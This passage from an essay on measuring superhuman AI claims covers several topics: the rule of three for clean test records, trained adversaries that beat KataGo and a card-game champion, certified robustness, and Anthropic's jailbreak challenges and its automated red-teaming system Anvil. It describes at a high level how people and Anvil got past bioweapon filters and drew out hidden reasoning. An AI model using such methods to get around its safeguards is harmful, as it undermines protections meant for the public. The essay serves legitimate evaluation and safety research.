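$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

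$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the system would get through 3,000 trials without a failure less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower. A perfect system would produce the same record, and a system that fails once in 2,000 trials on average would produce it about 22% of the time.

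The bound shrinks slowly, so a tester who wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. With few trials, the exact equation is more accurate than the approximation. ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against professionals give an upper bound of 14% on its chance of losing, so its true win rate was probably at least 86%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 83% matches the same calculation with 2.5% in place of 5%.

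### When the opponent picks the situation

The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble the ones in the test. To see what happens when they don't, consider a single kind of situation that the system handles badly, and write

$$p = q \times f$$

where $q$ is how often the situation comes up and $f$ is how often the system fails when it does. A test on ordinary games measures only the product.

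Suppose vulnerable rings come up in one ordinary game in 2,000, and a Go program loses 97% of those games. It then loses to rings in a little under one game in 2,000, and a test of 3,000 games has a 23% chance of including no such loss. An attacker who knows how to build a ring can raise $q$, the share of games with a ring, nearly to 1. The failure rate then rises to about 97%, although the program hasn't changed. More ordinary games would tighten the bound on the failure rate $p$, but if a situation never comes up in ordinary play, even an endless clean record can't rule out that the program fails every time it faces that situation.

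KataGo fits this pattern. As far as its attackers knew, nobody had found either of their exploits in three years of public use. Few AI systems are publicly used for that long before people rely on them.

Assuming that game results are independent is also a mistake when the opponent learns. Two-fifths of the way through its training, the cyclic adversary still almost never beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped there would have recorded almost no losses for KataGo, but the adversary went on to win more than 95% of its games at that setting.

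### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Who or what selects the situations | What a clean result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matches | Opponents trying to play well | Failures are rare in ordinary use |
| Open challenge with prizes | People looking for failures | People with that much time, skill and access didn't find one |
| Trained adversary | A program rewarded only for beating the system | That training method didn't find one with that much computing |
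| Formal certificate | A mathematical definition | The guaranteed kind of failure doesn't exist within the defined set |

Safeguards can hold for most of a public challenge and still fail before it ends. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past filters meant to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on every question. If the challenge had lasted only five days, it would have ended before anyone got through all eight.

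The 339 participants who cleared at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge between them. Anthropic points out that they had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have spotted repeated attempts and responded. The result therefore doesn't show that a real attacker would have succeeded so quickly. But quick feedback and a fixed target, which KataGo's adversary also had, make a test more thorough.

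An earlier bounty had ended without a universal jailbreak, even though 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000. But the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions. A filter that blocked everything would never be jailbroken, so finding no jailbreak means little unless the tester also measures how well the system does its ordinary job.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper from Anthropic, reports a more useful clean record than the prototype's. The new filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Participants in the 2025 challenge put in more than twice as many hours, although hours are a crude measure because one expert may achieve more in a day than a hundred beginners.

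### Two equal players, one much easier to beat

It is hard to tell from ordinary matches who plays better, even though that is what they are designed to measure. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studies Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without searching during play. Rubin built an agent that imitates the competition's runner-up but also searches. It considers several plans for its turn, guesses many possible hands and decks for the opponent, and picks the plan that does best on average.

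Under the competition's time limit, Rubin's agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. A match of 1,000 games would have had a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, too wide to show which program was better.

Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each program, using a method that other researchers had already used on ByteRL. One version of the searching agent was about level with ByteRL in direct play, but its attacker won only 61.9% of their games, while the attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1%.

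Rubin warns that the head-to-head games and the attacks used different settings, so their results aren't fully comparable. During the attacks, the searching agent knew which cards were in its opponent's deck, and it beat ByteRL about 60% of the time. It may therefore have been the stronger player under those conditions, which would explain some of the gap. The study also covers only the part of the game after the players have built their decks, and nobody has attacked the agent at the full amount of search it used in the 10,000 games.

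ByteRL won its competition but then lost nine games in ten to an opponent built to beat it. A version of Rubin's agent that guessed 64 possible worlds instead of 16 had a stronger record, yet it lost more often to its attacker, 69.3% of the time.

A trained adversary's win is conclusive evidence that the system has a weakness, since anyone can replay the games. A loss is harder to interpret because it may reflect the adversary's method. The poker attacker lost when it could choose among only a few bet sizes but won heavily when it had 56. A tester who reports that no adversary succeeded should therefore also report how the adversaries were trained, what they could see and how much computing power they used.

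### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. For an image classifier, it usually guarantees that no change to a photograph smaller than some distance $r$ will change the classifier's answer. In one common method, randomised smoothing, the program adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, classifies each copy, and takes the most popular answer. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the guaranteed distance:

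$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $a$ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and $b$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Because the votes are a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

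If $\sigma = 0.25$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, then $r = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value moves by about a fifth of one step on the usual 255-step scale. The certificate would not cover a larger change to the whole picture, even if a person could not see it.

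Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such guarantees do not yet amount to security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that would change the answer, but it does not show that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier calls it a dog, the classifier may certify that wrong answer. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same answer for every input with the same 75% vote, which is useless even though it can certify everything.

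Cullen and colleagues also note that a certificate covers only the kinds of change in its definition. A certificate for pixel changes up to a certain size is unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture. A user who hears "guaranteed" may drop other precautions. An attacker who can see the certificates learns which changes might fool the system and which can't, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

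The first objection matters less in testing than in everyday use, where nobody has the correct labels. On a test set with reliable labels, a researcher can count the photographs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies, and that count measures worst-case performance within the stated distance. The limit on what a certificate covers is harder to get around. Cepheus's computed exploitability covers every strategy an opponent could use in its version of poker, because the rules define them all. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that could happen to a photograph, let alone a conversation.

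### Is AI better than people at finding failures?

If people can't search hard enough for a system's failures, a developer can have another AI do it. The claim that this AI searches better than people then needs the same scrutiny as any other superhuman claim.

The best-documented case is the automated system, later named Anvil, that Anthropic used to meet its red-teaming goal in October 2026. It runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each adjusts its attempts based on the replies it gets.

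The test on biological weapons filters used eight questions from the bounties and three generations of filters, giving 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the system's results with the best human submissions. The system did better in 23 cases and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months. The 24 results aren't independent, since each question was used with all three generations of filters, but they are too one-sided for luck to be a good explanation.

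*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), 智东西's summary of the technical post that Anthropic published in November, describes a bounty on the biological filters in which people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The participants were motivated, but 430 hours is about a ninth of the time that went into the 2025 public challenge. Anvil also had a tool for examining the filters' scores. If the bounty participants had nothing similar, some of Anvil's lead came from better access.

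The size of the lead can also depend on what counts as a success. A computer hacking test again had 24 combinations, made up of six tasks and four protected models. Anvil succeeded in all 24. Outside experts attempted 22 and reported success in 11, but Anthropic disallowed nine of these because the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards for part of the work. Under Anthropic's rule, Anvil led 24 to 2. The rule makes sense for measuring the safeguards on one model, but a real attacker could use any number of models. If all the experts' reported successes are counted, Anvil's lead narrows to 24 to 11.

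A third test, on getting protected models to reveal their hidden reasoning, supports the narrower claim that Anvil was faster and covered more tasks than human experts. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for the experts, but the worst leaks each found were about equally serious.

### Does beating the testers mean that few failures remain?

Anthropic's results suggest that a system can beat people on the severity of what it finds and still overlook many things that people try. The company took samples of attempts by people and by Anvil on the biological filters, and had Claude sort the approaches into 54 kinds. Both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. The human-only approaches scored lower on the whole, with a median of 0.38 against 0.65 for the Anvil-only ones, so what Anvil overlooked was mostly less serious.

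The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many kinds neither side used. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If two searches are independent and every item is equally easy to find, the expected number that both miss is

$$\frac{18 \times 6}{30} = 3.6$$

That number is small, but it is probably too low. Some approaches are easier to think of than others, so both sides will tend to find and miss the same ones. Researchers can also give Anvil starting ideas, which would increase the overlap if those ideas came from people. Each kind of approach can also have many variations, as rings do in Go, and a filter that blocks one variation may let another through.

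A comparison between two automated systems is more direct evidence. With similar budgets, Anthropic's previous best system succeeded on 75 of 124 hacking tasks and Anvil succeeded on 118. Anyone relying on the older system would have listed 49 tasks as safe, and at least 43 of those were not. Anthropic also found that Anvil generally succeeds more often when the Claude model behind it is stronger, so a filter that withstands this year's version may fail against next year's.

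A developer can learn more from a strong red-teaming system by measuring how much work a break takes than by counting passes and failures. As Anthropic improved the filters that protect hidden reasoning, the share of old, recorded attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly 80-fold reduction. But Anvil, which could adapt its attacks, needed only about three times as many requests before half its sessions produced a substantial leak. The number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1.

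Anthropic also looked at attempts by real users, whose success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 33.8% to zero. It cautions that other safeguards changed in the same period, so the new filters may not account for the whole drop. This is another result with no successes, and the rule of three can bound the true success rate only if the number of attempts is known.

### Standards for the human side

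The rule of three and the search for failures both concern the machine, but a superhuman claim also needs a sound measurement of people. Small or poorly documented human baselines have undermined several claims about images and language. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) recommends how to design, run and report these baselines, and turns the recommendations into a checklist. Wei and colleagues used the checklist to review 115 existing baselines and concluded that current practice was neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI.

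Much of the advice is ordinary good practice in fields that routinely test people. Researchers should decide which population the participants are meant to represent, recruit enough of them, give people and machines the same questions under comparable conditions, and report how uncertain both scores are. They should also publish the participants' instructions, pay and time allowed, because readers can't judge a human score without them.

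By these standards, Anthropic's comparison does well at using the same questions but less well at keeping conditions comparable. Even a baseline that met every item on the checklist would measure only how well people do the task. A researcher has to report separately how hard anyone tried to make the machine fail.

### Rewriting "the system is superhuman at Go"

No amount of searching can prove that a Go program has no exploit. A claim can still report how much searching there has been, so that readers can compare it with what a likely attacker would spend. "The system is superhuman at Go" gives them nothing to compare. For KataGo's strongest network of 2022, it could become:

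In even games of ordinary Go on a 19-by-19 board, KataGo with 512 visits per move would beat the highest-rated human about 98 times in 100, according to an estimate based on chains of ratings rather than a match. Attackers who could run their own copy of the program and see its network's outputs, but not its weights, used 2,223 GPU-days to train an adversary against it. Under computer scoring rules, the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

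The first two sentences describe ordinary play. The rest is for anyone who plans to use the program where someone might gain from making it lose. It also shows that the two measurements used different amounts of search. The adversary beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, where it was stronger than at the 512 visits used for the estimate.

Each new version needs its own figures. KataGo's developers began releasing transformers in 2026, and any superhuman claim about those networks would have to state that nobody has published a search for weaknesses using a newly trained adversary. If the developers left this out, the newest networks would look safer than the old ones only because nobody had reported attacking them.
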